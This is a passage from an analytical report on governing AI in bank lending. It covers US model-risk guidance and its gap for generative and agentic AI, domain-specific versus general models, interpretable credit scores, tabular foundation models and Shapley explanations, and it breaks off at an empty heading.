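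The definition of a model matters most for the payslip error. SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. If the lender were a large bank, this would cover its scoring model but not its approval rules, because the definition excludes deterministic rule-based software. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI, and therefore the payslip reader and the agent. The error thus arose in one excluded system and caused harm through another. A diligent validator could still find it by tracing the income figure back to the payslip, because SR 26-2 includes input quality in both model risk and model testing, and the reader supplies an input to the score.

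### The gap for generative AI and agents

The agencies say they excluded generative and agentic AI because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving". A Federal Reserve (2026) official said in a speech in May that other risk-management practices should support these tools in ways that encourage innovation. The official also said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, according to the text republished by the Bank for International Settlements.

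*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, makes two further arguments for flexibility. First, full validation before launch is nearly impossible when a tool's vendor keeps updating it and its users keep finding new uses for it. Second, refusing to use a model also carries risks. Criminals can use AI to find weaknesses in a bank's software without waiting for approval, and spending months validating defensive tools may leave a bank less safe.

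The second argument is persuasive for cyber defence but less so for lending, where nobody is attacking the lender while it tests a payslip reader. The first is too broad, because although a fraud detector that keeps retraining itself changes after testing, a language model on a fixed version does not, and a sample of 600 payslips would test it quite well. The agencies could also have extended SR 26-2's allowance for urgent cases to generative AI and required tighter limits until testing was complete.

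American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, another opinion article, takes the opposing view. It accepts that the old guidance fitted language models badly, but objects to removing it without a replacement. SR 11-7 gave each model an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. When several agents work in sequence, each using the previous one's output, it is less obvious who is responsible for an error that passes through all of them. The lender already has this problem, since every system after the payslip reader worked as intended.

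The gap may also become more important. Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) quotes the OCC as expecting that banks may consider wider use of generative and agentic AI for "material financial decisions". The OCC report also lists a lack of explainability and unsettled validation methods among the difficulties.

By June, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine bank examination, according to Reuters reporting summarised by Quartz (2026). Examiners asked about technical limits on models, how human review was organised and emergency shutdown. They asked mainly to gather facts and did not require particular practices. PYMNTS's *Fed’s Bowman Says Tailored AI Supervision Drives Financial Inclusion* reports that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, sought comment on proposed sound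 practices for AI governance the same month.

State supervisors went further in September, when their umbrella group published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them far below SR 26-2's $30 billion threshold, so the playbook could reach lenders that the federal guidance largely leaves out. Later that month, a group of attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

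The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examiners on 4 November that is the most direct response to the gap. The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI, and its 16 components cover areas including permitted uses, human review, testing, records, vendors and recovery from failures. Examiners may look for tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation where a failure would have worse consequences. An examiner using the framework would have good reason to ask about the payslip reader.

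Even so, the framework only partly answers the objection. The OCC describes what banks "may" or "could" do, and Morrison Foerster reads the document as creating no supervisory expectations or enforceable requirements for them. A bank can now predict its examiner's questions, but it has no standard for judging whether its answers are good enough. The OCC also wrote the framework only for its own examiners. As a step toward a joint approach, the April announcement in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a public request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

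Guidance on suppliers may prove just as important, because many lenders rent their language models. Four federal agencies have proposed new guidance on third-party risk, and the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) gave the public more time to respond in November.

### What governance costs, and whether it prevents failures

Orrick reports that SR 11-7 drove "substantial compliance investment", particularly in periodic validation, documentation and organisational structures, but gives no amount. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it forecast compliance costs of €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It also forecast that human oversight would cost the user €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

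They can at least be compared with the lender's workload. If staff checked 600 payslips a month at two minutes each, the work would take 240 hours a year. At €30 an hour, it would cost €7,200, which is most of the Commission's allowance for oversight. The check would still take only 20 hours a month, compared with 1,000 to process every application by hand. However, the sample would only show that the reader makes mistakes, and nearly all of the individual errors would remain until someone fixed the cause.

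Delay also does harm, which is easier to overlook because it doesn't appear on an invoice. Suppose a new scoring model would wrongly refuse 50 fewer good borrowers a month than the old one. If validation and sign-off take two months, the lender turns away 100 good borrowers it would have accepted with the new model. The delay may well be justified if the new model has a serious fault that testing would find, but it probably isn't for a minor update to a well-understood model. This difference is the best practical argument for risk tiers.

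There is less evidence on whether governance reduces failures. The second American Banker article attributes part of the losses in 2008 to weak model governance. It also notes that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal auditors, yet both companies collapsed in accounting scandals. These cases suggest that having the right committees is not enough, but they can't show how many failures good governance prevents.

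The figures on agents in this debate come from companies that sell related services. The article cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which only 21% of companies said they had a mature model for governing agents, although close to three-quarters planned to deploy them within two years. It also cites the AI company Galileo's finding that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of downstream decisions within four hours. Neither figure compares the failure rates of companies with strong and weak governance.

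Such a comparison would be difficult even with good data. A company that monitors its systems closely will record more incidents than one that doesn't, so better governance can make the numbers seem worse. Companies also tend to govern their riskiest systems most strictly. A lender could get a fairer answer by introducing the monthly payslip check in a randomly chosen half of its branches and later having an independent team reread a sample of files from every branch. If the branches with the check had wrongly refused fewer applicants, the lender could weigh that benefit against the hours spent on the check.

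## Are domain-specific models more accurate and easier to audit than general-purpose ones?

The lender could read its payslips with a general-purpose model or one made for financial documents. Vendors of domain-specific models usually promise that the models make fewer mistakes in their field and are easier to audit. Tests of accuracy give mixed results that depend heavily on the task. Researchers have tested auditability much less, and most of the audit advantages that vendors describe come from how a company runs a model, so a general-purpose model can have them too.

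### Four kinds of domain-specific system

Vendors use the label for at least four kinds of system, and each leaves an auditor with different evidence:

- Training from scratch means building a new model mainly from one field's text. The developer can, in principle, document everything the model learned from.
- Fine-tuning means training an existing general model further on material from the field. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, describe three ways to do this: feeding the model large amounts of the field's text, showing it worked examples, and rewarding it for better answers. The result also keeps whatever the original model learned, often from data that the company cannot see.
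- Retrieval leaves the model unchanged. Software searches a curated library, such as medical journals or the lender's credit policy, and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. A reviewer can open the same passages.
- A product built around a general model adds prompts, forms and checks for one profession. Its vendor may replace the underlying model without telling customers.

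Many products combine several of these, so if the lender buys a "financial document model", it should ask which kinds it is getting. For a fine-tuned model, the auditor needs the versions of the original model and the added training. For a retrieval system, the auditor needs the library as it stood on the day of the decision.

### Contracts, regulations and insurance forms

Contract extraction closely resembles payslip reading, because the model has to find specific facts in a document and copy them correctly. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared Olava Extract, a model fine-tuned to find 26 fields in a contract, such as the parties, end date and total value, with five general models. The test used 24 public contracts in which lawyers had labelled 508 correct answers.

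Precision is the share of a model's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the model finds. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so both must be high for a model to score well. "Micro" F1 pools the answers from all 26 fields before the calculation. The last two columns below give the published rates as approximate numbers of answers.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Micro F1 | Correct answers missed | Wrong answers given |
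|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olava Extract | 0.812 | 0.874 | 0.842 | 64 | 103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.783 | 0.860 | 0.820 | 71 | 121 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.686 | 0.902 | 0.779 | 50 | 210 |

Olava Extract came first, but it gave only about seven more correct answers and 18 fewer wrong ones than Gemini. If it had got one average contract entirely wrong, its F1 would have fallen to about 0.81 and Gemini would have led. Lincoln and colleagues ran each model only once and calculated no confidence intervals. They work for Onit, which makes Olava Extract.

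The ranking also depends on treating missed answers and wrong answers as equally important. GPT-5.4 had the lowest F1 of the six models but missed the fewest correct answers. A lawyer who must find every termination right before a merger might prefer it and accept the extra work of discarding wrong answers.

The averages also hide results on the fields that matter most to a lender. Olava Extract, the specialised model, scored 0.333 on a contract's annual value, which is one of the fields most like the income on a payslip. Three of the five general models scored higher, with Claude Opus 4.6 the best at 0.476. The scoring did not convert currency formats, so it may have marked some correct amounts as wrong.

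Olava Extract also had an advantage in the test because its developers had trained it on 89,517 labels in the required answer format, whereas the general models received instructions but no worked examples. A large general model had generated those labels, so some of the specialised model's skill comes from the same kind of system it was compared with.

Olava Extract's cost saving is more convincing than its gain in accuracy, though the size of the saving is uncertain. Lincoln and colleagues report 78% to 97%, but their cost table implies 88% to 96%, with Olava Extract at $0.018 a contract and the general models at $0.149 to $0.456. The test used two graphics processors (GPUs) at $4.01 an hour each, and the $0.018 appears to cover only one of them for the 6 minutes 27 seconds that the batch took. Including both raises the cost to about $0.036 a contract, still 76% less than the cheapest general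 model. If the same system processed contracts one at a time, the two GPUs would cost about $0.29 a contract, more than four of the five general models cost.

Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop, in *Transforming AI from Generalist Tools to Specialised Teammates*, report much larger gains in accuracy. They compared how well a small specialised model and general ones sorted regulatory documents into categories. On anti-money-laundering documents, the specialised model beat the best vendor-hosted general model by 16 percentage points, or 38%. These figures imply scores of roughly 58 and 42 out of 100 respectively, so the specialised model was far better but still not close to reliable. On cryptocurrency documents, the implied scores are about 50 and 29.

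They also estimate that the specialised model cuts review time by about 40% compared with labelling documents by hand. They calculated this by applying the test results to a model of the workflow, but timing real reviewers would be better evidence. Cambridge's business school published the white paper, but the paper carries Regulatory Genome's logo and describes the RegGenome model as the authors' own, so it is best read as a developer's test of its own model.

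In a third example, *HEALTHADMINBENCH* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 135 administrative tasks, such as requesting an insurer's approval for treatment, using simulated hospital records, insurers' websites and a fax system. The best commercial agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, completed 36.3% of the tasks. Fine-tuning an open model on 100 training tasks raised its success on unseen tasks by 23 percentage points, which put it 14 points ahead of the best closed agent.

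Some of that gain probably came from learning how the simulated websites work, which would limit how far the result applies to other software. But an insurer whose staff use the same few systems every day might want a model to learn those systems in this way. The benefit could shrink quickly if one of those systems were redesigned.

Specialisation may have helped in all three tasks because the right output has a fixed form and developers can produce many examples of it. Reading payslips fits that description well, but writing to a customer about an unusual complaint does not.

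### Why medical studies disagree

There are many more comparisons in medicine, and their results conflict. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that small models trained on clinical notes substantially outperformed general models that relied on prompts alone. Later that year, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) found that GPT-4, given carefully designed prompts, scored well above Med-PaLM 2, a model specialised for medicine, on medical question-answering tests.

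Two studies in 2026 revisited the question with commercial products. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 US physicians to compare pairs of answers to 620 real questions without knowing which system had written each answer. One system was OpenEvidence, a specialised tool that answers clinical questions with references. The other three were general models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each physician received questions from their own specialty.

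OpenEvidence ranked first on accuracy, usefulness, source quality, completeness and ease of verification. On accuracy, its win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate, while Claude and Gemini won about as often as they lost. The advantage was 23 points among physicians without an OpenEvidence account and 34 points among account holders, so familiarity with the product may explain part of the result but not all of it.

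OpenEvidence helped plan the study's data collection, supplied the questions from its own platform, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the researchers was affiliated with the company, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed, 1.2% completed the survey, and they may not be typical.

The study is good evidence that physicians thought OpenEvidence's answers looked easier to check, but it did not measure whether they could find an error faster. Two-thirds of the physicians had to judge which answer was easier to verify without seeing citations. The median time for a comparison was 127 seconds, too short to read many sources. When two physicians judged the same pair of answers, their agreement on this question was only slightly better than chance (a weighted kappa of 9%, where 100% is perfect agreement).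 Among physicians who did see citations, OpenEvidence's lead on verification grew from 26 to 60 points, but the style of the citations could have revealed which system was which.

The other study, described in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), reached the opposite conclusion. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on two standard benchmarks, where a panel of AI models graded the answers. Peer reviewers objected that the general models might have been trained on the benchmark answers. The researchers then added 100 questions based on real physician queries and had blinded physicians grade the answers, and the general models again did better.

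OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging serious flaws and an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had sought access to its system for a competing product. Oermann stood by the study and said the authors had disclosed their relevant interests. UpToDate criticised the small sample and the lack of a rigorous clinical standard for correct answers.

The choice of questions may explain much of the disagreement. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU questions came from a hospital version of ChatGPT, whereas their own came from OpenEvidence. Physicians may take different problems to each tool, and each kind of tool did better on questions from its own users. Spichak quotes the physician Adam Rodman, who uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but asks a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. The lender faces a similar problem, because a vendor's test on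 neatly printed payslips from large employers would be little evidence of how well the model reads blurred photographs of handwritten ones.

Benchmarks that test many models help separate the effects of specialisation and size. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks. Most of the medical models beat the general models they were built from. For example, fine-tuning raised the average win rate of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from 0.461 to 0.502. (Parameters are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts.) But large general models such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 ranked highest. *BRIDGE* (2025), which compared 95 models on clinical text, found much the same, and its best medical model ranked 14th.

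Specialisation can also worsen performance. Ren and colleagues found that MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, scored 17% higher than its general base model on a group of standard medical benchmarks. But it scored 27% lower than the base model when both had to choose drugs and procedures for 1,000 real hospital admissions. Training on exam-like questions had apparently made the model better at exams but worse at the decisions a hospital would need it for. A lender could make the same mistake by fine-tuning its payslip reader on tidy, artificial payslips.

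Xue, Quadri and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma*, found an even larger gap on photographs of wounds. ChatGPT answered 72.5% of the clinical questions correctly, compared with 40% for the best medical model. However, the test included only 20 wounds and gave no credit for hedged answers, even where caution might have been sensible.

These results do not show that fine-tuning is useless. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* points out that medical and general models usually differ in age, size and training as well as specialisation. A small medical model that performs worse than a far larger general one may still be good value. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports a 500-fold difference in computing cost between MedGemma 4B and the most expensive model in its comparison.

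*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) ranked two medical systems, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence, first and second out of ten overall. OpenEvidence scored 0.449, almost the same as the best general model's 0.446. It came first on cases built from real laboratory reports but seventh on standardised cases. The researchers warn against drawing conclusions about medical systems in general from two examples. Still, OpenEvidence's results show that a buyer might learn little from an overall ranking about how well a system performs a particular task.

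### Is a specialised system easier to audit?

Lincoln and colleagues describe contract review with a specialised model as "more predictable, auditable, and deployable" within a company's own infrastructure. They measured accuracy, cost and speed but did not test whether the results were easier to audit.

The test required the model to return the exact passage that supported each answer, which would certainly help an auditor. If the lender's payslip reader did this, software could check that the quoted line appeared on the payslip and contained the extracted figure. An underwriter could then compare the line and the figure at a glance. But the five general models also had to return supporting passages, so the benefit came from the required output format, which the lender could request from almost any capable model.

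Self-hosting, or running the model on hardware the company controls, has three further advantages. The company can keep one version for as long as it likes, so the model does not change between validation and use. It can store complete logs without depending on what a vendor chooses to provide. It can also keep customers' documents on its own systems, which makes it easier to determine who had access to them.

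A company can get all three from a general model if its developer has released the parameters for download, while a specialised product can lack them. OpenEvidence had no version number, so Feng and colleagues could identify the version they tested only by the date, 15 June 2026. If a physician had relied on an answer that day and a patient later complained, an investigator could easily check the answer against the cited papers, but the system could be hard to audit because it might be unclear exactly which version had produced the answer.

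Good citations are also less common than the marketing suggests. In part of their benchmark, Zhao and colleagues gave credit for stating the medical rule that applied to a patient and naming a source for it. The ten models earned an average of only 16.5% of the available points. Baichuan-M4 did best with 34.4%. That is a real advantage for one specialised model, but a reviewer would still have to find most of the evidence.

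Consistent answers also matter to auditors. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop report that leading general models gave different answers to identical questions up to 100 times as often as their specialised model. If the lender's system categorised the same document differently on consecutive days, an auditor couldn't easily tell whether a rule had changed or the model's output had varied. Fixing the model version removes one cause of such differences, but it isn't enough to make results exactly reproducible.

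### What self-hosting costs

A company that hosts its own model takes on work that a vendor would otherwise do. Its staff have to secure the servers, install updates, keep old versions for handling complaints, and be on call for failures. They also have to repeat the independent validation after each significant change, which for the lender includes the 20-hour test on 600 payslips. If the lender fine-tunes the model itself, it also needs to record the training data and settings, since nobody else will have them.

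As a rough estimate from the costs in the Olava Extract study, processing 10,000 contracts a month would cost about $360 on two GPUs running full batches, compared with $1,490 for the cheapest general model. The $1,130 saved each month would pay for only a few days of an engineer's time. Payslips are far shorter than contracts, so the lender would probably save less.

Each contract costs more to process if the GPUs sit idle. Renting two of them continuously at the study's price would cost about $5,900 a month, and the company would need to process more than 39,000 contracts a month before that cost less than using the cheapest general model. A lender that needs answers within minutes cannot always avoid idle time by waiting to fill a batch.

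A downloaded model is also not always cheaper to run. Warner and colleagues estimated that the best open general model in their tests, GLM-4.7, cost more per question than the most economical vendor-hosted models. It generated over five times as much text as GPT-5.2 and scored slightly lower. For many companies, control over versions and data will be a better reason to self-host than saving money, and they should expect to pay for that control.

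### Are small neural networks easier to understand?

Vendors often present small models as more transparent than large ones, which is plausible for a points-based score with ten factors. But even the small clinical models from 2023 had 345 million parameters, too many for a person to read, and reading them would not explain how the model works.

"Small" can also be misleading. Olava Extract is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. Lincoln and colleagues count such models as small if the active part is small, even when the whole model is much larger. This is a reasonable way to describe running costs but a poor guide to how much an auditor would have to inspect, since different parts of the model may be active for different words.

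An auditor benefits more from access to a model's parameters than from a small number of them. Ren and colleagues found that the medical model ClinicalGPT-R1 performed 20% worse than its base model on standard tests, and they traced the likely cause to irregularities in its parameters. They could do this because the model was open, whereas outsiders cannot examine the parameters of a closed model of any size.

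Small models do cost less to test. The lender could run thousands of altered payslips through one, changing the font, the layout or the position of the income figure, to see when it makes mistakes. A narrow task also makes testing easier. If a model can only choose among 20 document categories, validators can measure its errors in each one, whereas a model that writes free text can fail in ways nobody thought to test. But these tests don't show why a model behaves as it does.

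### How long does an advantage last?

General models improve so quickly that a specialised model may lose its lead before the company has recovered the cost of adopting it. Ren and colleagues compared 13 small medical models with the general models they were built from and with newer general ones. One of the newer models, Qwen3-8B, had no medical fine-tuning but had a higher average score on the standard tests than any of the 13. Warner and colleagues found a similar result with a larger medical model, Baichuan-M2, which beat its own base model but fell slightly behind a newer general model on questions with checkable answers, though it remained ahead on open-ended ones.

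Prices are falling even faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. By Onit's own figures, the cheapest general model cost about eight times as much as Olava Extract. If Epoch AI's rate applied to contract extraction and Olava Extract's price stayed the same, the gap would close in about ten months.

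Olava Extract's developers can fine-tune a newer and cheaper base model, and might keep their lead by doing so regularly. But each new version needs validating, which weakens the argument that a specialised model gives auditors a stable system to examine. A company that keeps the same version avoids repeated tests but misses the improvements in newer models.

A domain-specific model may also need retraining when its field changes. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop trained one model on several sets of regulatory categories, then tested it on sets it had never seen. It achieved a weighted F1 score of 0.38, compared with 0.31 for the baseline, an untrained open model, so the training carried over to new categories only in part. A bank using such a model might have to retrain it when a regulator introduced a new type of report, whereas it could give a general model the new categories in a prompt and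 test the result the same day.

The lender can best protect itself against a bad choice by testing any new model on its own set of labelled payslips, which takes an afternoon of computing time. Small differences between models may still be due to chance. For example, one model might misread three of the 600 payslips and another might misread six different ones. Two equally good models that made nine such errors between them would differ by at least that much about half the time. When the results are that close, the lender would do better to choose based on price, the quality of the logs, and whether the vendor will guarantee a fixed version.

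## Does knowing why a model decided as it did cost accuracy?

When two models are almost equally accurate, a lender can pick the one that is easier to check. The choice is harder if one model is more accurate but nobody can follow its calculation. A lender can learn why a model decided as it did from an interpretable model's own calculation, a post-hoc explanation or a language model's reasoning trace. An interpretable model may be less accurate. Post-hoc explanations and reasoning traces don't change accuracy, but the reasons they give may be incomplete or wrong.

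### A credit score that anyone can add up

A points-based score is the plainest kind of interpretable model. The lender could use one with four factors, here with made-up numbers:

| Factor | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | Under 3,000: 0 points | 3,000 to 3,999: 20 | 4,000 or more: 35 |
| Missed payments in two years | Two or more: 0 | One: 20 | None: 40 |
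| Time in current job | Under one year: 5 | One to five years: 15 | Over five years: 25 |
| Share of card limit in use | Over 70%: 0 | 30% to 70%: 15 | Under 30%: 30 |

The lender approves applicants with 100 points or more, refuses those below 90 and sends the rest to an underwriter. The applicant with the misread payslip has no missed payments, has spent three years in the same job and uses 20% of their card limit. With the misread income of 2,400, they score 0 + 40 + 15 + 30 = 85 points, so the lender refuses them. The lender would approve them with their true income of 4,200, which would raise their score to 120.

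Developers usually derive the points from logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the logarithm of the odds of repayment. They then scale and round the estimates. If a score of 100 means repayment odds of 20 to 1 and every extra 20 points doubles the odds, a score of 85 means odds of about 12 to 1, or a 7.8% chance of default. A score of 120 means odds of 40 to 1, or a 2.4% chance.

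An underwriter can redo this calculation with a pencil and see that the low income cost the applicant 35 points.

### Is the trade-off a myth?

Many people assume that simple models must predict worse. Hamilton Mann argues in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that clear boundaries and a small number of factors limit how much of the available information a model can use. The article gives no data on how much this reduces accuracy.

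Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The argument mainly concerns structured data, such as tables with columns for income or other meaningful measurements. Rudin says complex methods often perform no better on such data than logistic regression or a short list of rules, once the data has been carefully prepared.

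Rudin describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. Switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1%, but reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. Rudin also discusses COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending using more than 130 inputs. A model with three rules about age and past crimes is about as accurate, but Rudin adds that a company would struggle to make money from such a simple model, while it can charge for COMPAS.

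Fewer inputs also mean fewer data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 4% of forms with four entries.

Rudin's claim is about what often happens, so a lender can't assume it holds for its own data. A 1% difference in accuracy may also matter more to a company that makes 10,000 decisions a month than to a team looking for faulty cables.

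### Additive models, boosted trees and foundation models

Both readable and opaque models have improved since 2018. Among the readable ones, the main advance is in generalised additive models, which replace each row of the points table with a curve:

log-odds of repayment = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(time in job) + …

An additive model gives each factor its own curve and adds up the results, so anyone can plot a curve and read off that factor's contribution. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a popular additive model, learns the curves through many small corrections and can include a few terms for pairs of factors.

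*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets and, after 68,500 runs, concluded that there was no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. But additive models are known to lose accuracy when the outcome depends mostly on combinations of many factors, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes. For example, heavy card use might be harmless for someone with a high income and a steady job, but a purely additive score deducts the same points for it whoever the applicant is.

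For a long time, the strongest opaque models for tables were boosted trees, such as CatBoost and LightGBM, which add up the predictions of hundreds of small decision trees. Newer tabular foundation models come already trained on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. A lender gives the model past loans with known outcomes alongside a new application, and the model makes a prediction without further training.

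TabArena, a public benchmark, compares all of these. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its rankings from late October 2026, when the team added its own foundation model. The results below cover 38 classification datasets, where the task is to predict a category such as "default" or "repay".

| Model | Type | Elo rating | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | Foundation model | 1,929 | 4.1% |
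| TabPFN-3 | Foundation model | 1,626 | 14.0% |
| CatBoost, tuned | Boosted trees | 1,391 | 19.2% |
| EBM, tuned | Additive | 1,268 | 22.7% |
| Linear, tuned | Linear | 1,027 | 33.1% |

*TabPFN-3* (2026), the model's technical report, defines both measures. Elo reflects how often a model beats the others, and a model with a 400-point lead over another is expected to beat it on 91% of datasets. Improvability is how much lower the best model's error is than the listed model's, averaged over the datasets.

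Elo makes small but consistent differences look large. By these ratings, CatBoost should beat the EBM on about two datasets in three, but the improvability figures imply that its error is only about 4% lower. The EBM's error is in turn about 14% lower than the linear model's, so a lender can gain a good deal of accuracy just by replacing straight lines with curves. LimiX-2 is well ahead of all of them, with about 19% less error than the EBM. (These percentages are approximate because they come from averages.)

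The EBM did worse on TabArena's 13 regression datasets, where models predict an amount, and CatBoost's error was about 7% lower than the EBM's. A lender may therefore give up more accuracy by using a readable model when it estimates the loss on each default than when it predicts who will default.

### How large is the loss in lending?

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. It measured accuracy mainly by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. TabPFN-3 averaged 0.764 and CatBoost 0.750.

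In a further test on six of the larger datasets, with untuned models and a default rate of 15%, TabPFN-3 reached 0.783, CatBoost 0.770 and logistic regression 0.716. Suppose 1,500 of the lender's 10,000 monthly applicants would default and the lender wants to refuse half of them. If the scores of defaulters and good borrowers follow bell curves with the same spread, the lender would also refuse about 1,780 good borrowers with logistic regression, 1,260 with CatBoost and 1,140 with TabPFN-3. With logistic regression, the lender would therefore refuse about 520 more good borrowers a month than with CatBoost.

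The loss from using a simple model was much smaller when data were scarce. With only 750 past loans, logistic regression scored 0.673 and CatBoost 0.677, although TabPFN-3 reached 0.700. When the researchers removed defaulters from the data until only 0.25% of the remaining borrowers had defaulted, logistic regression scored higher than CatBoost (0.689 against 0.683), but TabPFN-3 still led with 0.718.

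Logistic regression also predicted the overall default rate best. Its average forecast was within 0.1 percentage points of the true rate, while TabPFN-3 underestimated the rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 points on average. Such a bias matters more for setting aside money to cover losses than for deciding whom to approve. Developers can usually correct it afterwards, but a lender that looked only at AUC would not notice it.

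Baesens and colleagues did not test an additive model, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gap an EBM would close. Judging by the TabArena figures, it could close much of the gap between logistic regression and CatBoost, unless combinations of factors drive defaults. Rudin's argument therefore holds up fairly well when a good additive model is compared with boosted trees, but it is less convincing for plain logistic regression trained on plenty of data.

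Foundation models are the more serious challenge to the argument, though their lead may be smaller in practice. Cheng and colleagues report ratings that imply TabPFN-3 would beat CatBoost on 79% of TabArena's classification datasets but on only 61% of those in BeyondArena, a larger benchmark. Some of BeyondArena's tests use later periods or groups absent from the training data. These tests are closer to a lender's problem, because a lender trains its model on past borrowers and scores future ones.

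A foundation model also gives an auditor more to check, because its prediction depends on the past loans the lender supplies as well as on the model itself. Replacing those loans could change a decision even if the model version stayed the same.

The lender can measure the loss in accuracy by training an additive model and an opaque one on the same past loans and comparing their errors on later loans. It should try several interpretable models, because there may be no clear best one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification. The lender may reasonably prefer an interpretable model if the opaque one would prevent only ten good borrowers a month from being refused, but if it would prevent 500 refusals, insisting on an interpretable model does real harm to those borrowers.

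### Why the argument does not carry over to text and images

In a loan table, each column means the same thing for every applicant. An income of 2,400 always goes in the income column, so a model can give it a fixed number of points. But a dark pixel in the top left corner of a payslip photograph could be part of a digit, a logo or a thumb, depending on the pixels around it.

A word's significance also depends on its context. "Late" counts against a borrower in "often late with payments" but not in "never late with payments" or "her late husband". A score that gave each word a fixed number of points would miss most of this, and a model that included every relevant combination of words would be too large to read.

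Rudin accepts that deep learning performs far better on images and that interpretability is harder to define for them. Developers can still make parts of an image model interpretable, for example by having it compare a new case with known examples. But no points-based scoring table can match a neural network at reading payslips.

The lender can, however, keep the opaque part of its system small by using a language model only to extract the income and a readable score for every later step. An auditor can then compare the extracted figure with the payslip and recalculate everything that follows. If the language model read the whole file and recommended a decision, the auditor would have no separate figure to check.

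### Splitting a score with Shapley values

If the lender uses an opaque model, it can apply a post-hoc method to estimate how much each input contributed to the model's output. Shapley values, a popular choice, come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, the best-known software for calculating them, is now widely used in the credit industry, according to Baesens and colleagues.

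Suppose an opaque model uses only income and card use. It predicts a 5% chance of default for the average applicant and 17% for one particular applicant, so the method has to divide a difference of 12 percentage points. Knowing only the applicant's income would raise the prediction from 5% to 9%, and knowing only their card use would raise it to 7%. The contribution of each input depends on which one the calculation adds first:

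| Order | Income adds | Card use adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then card use | 4 points | 8 points |
| Card use, then income | 10 points | 2 points |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 7 points | 5 points |

With more inputs, the method averages over every possible order. For input i out of n, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs that doesn't include i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The sum covers every such set. Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software normally uses shortcuts or random samples.

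Shapley values always add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average, but they don't show how much of that difference comes from features acting in combination. In the example, low income alone adds 4 points to the predicted risk, heavy card use alone adds 2, and the combination adds another 6, which the method splits equally between the two features. A model that simply added 7 points for low income and 5 for heavy card use would have the same Shapley values. Yet an average income would lower this applicant's predicted risk by 10 points under the original model and by only 7 under the additive one.

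### When explanations disagree

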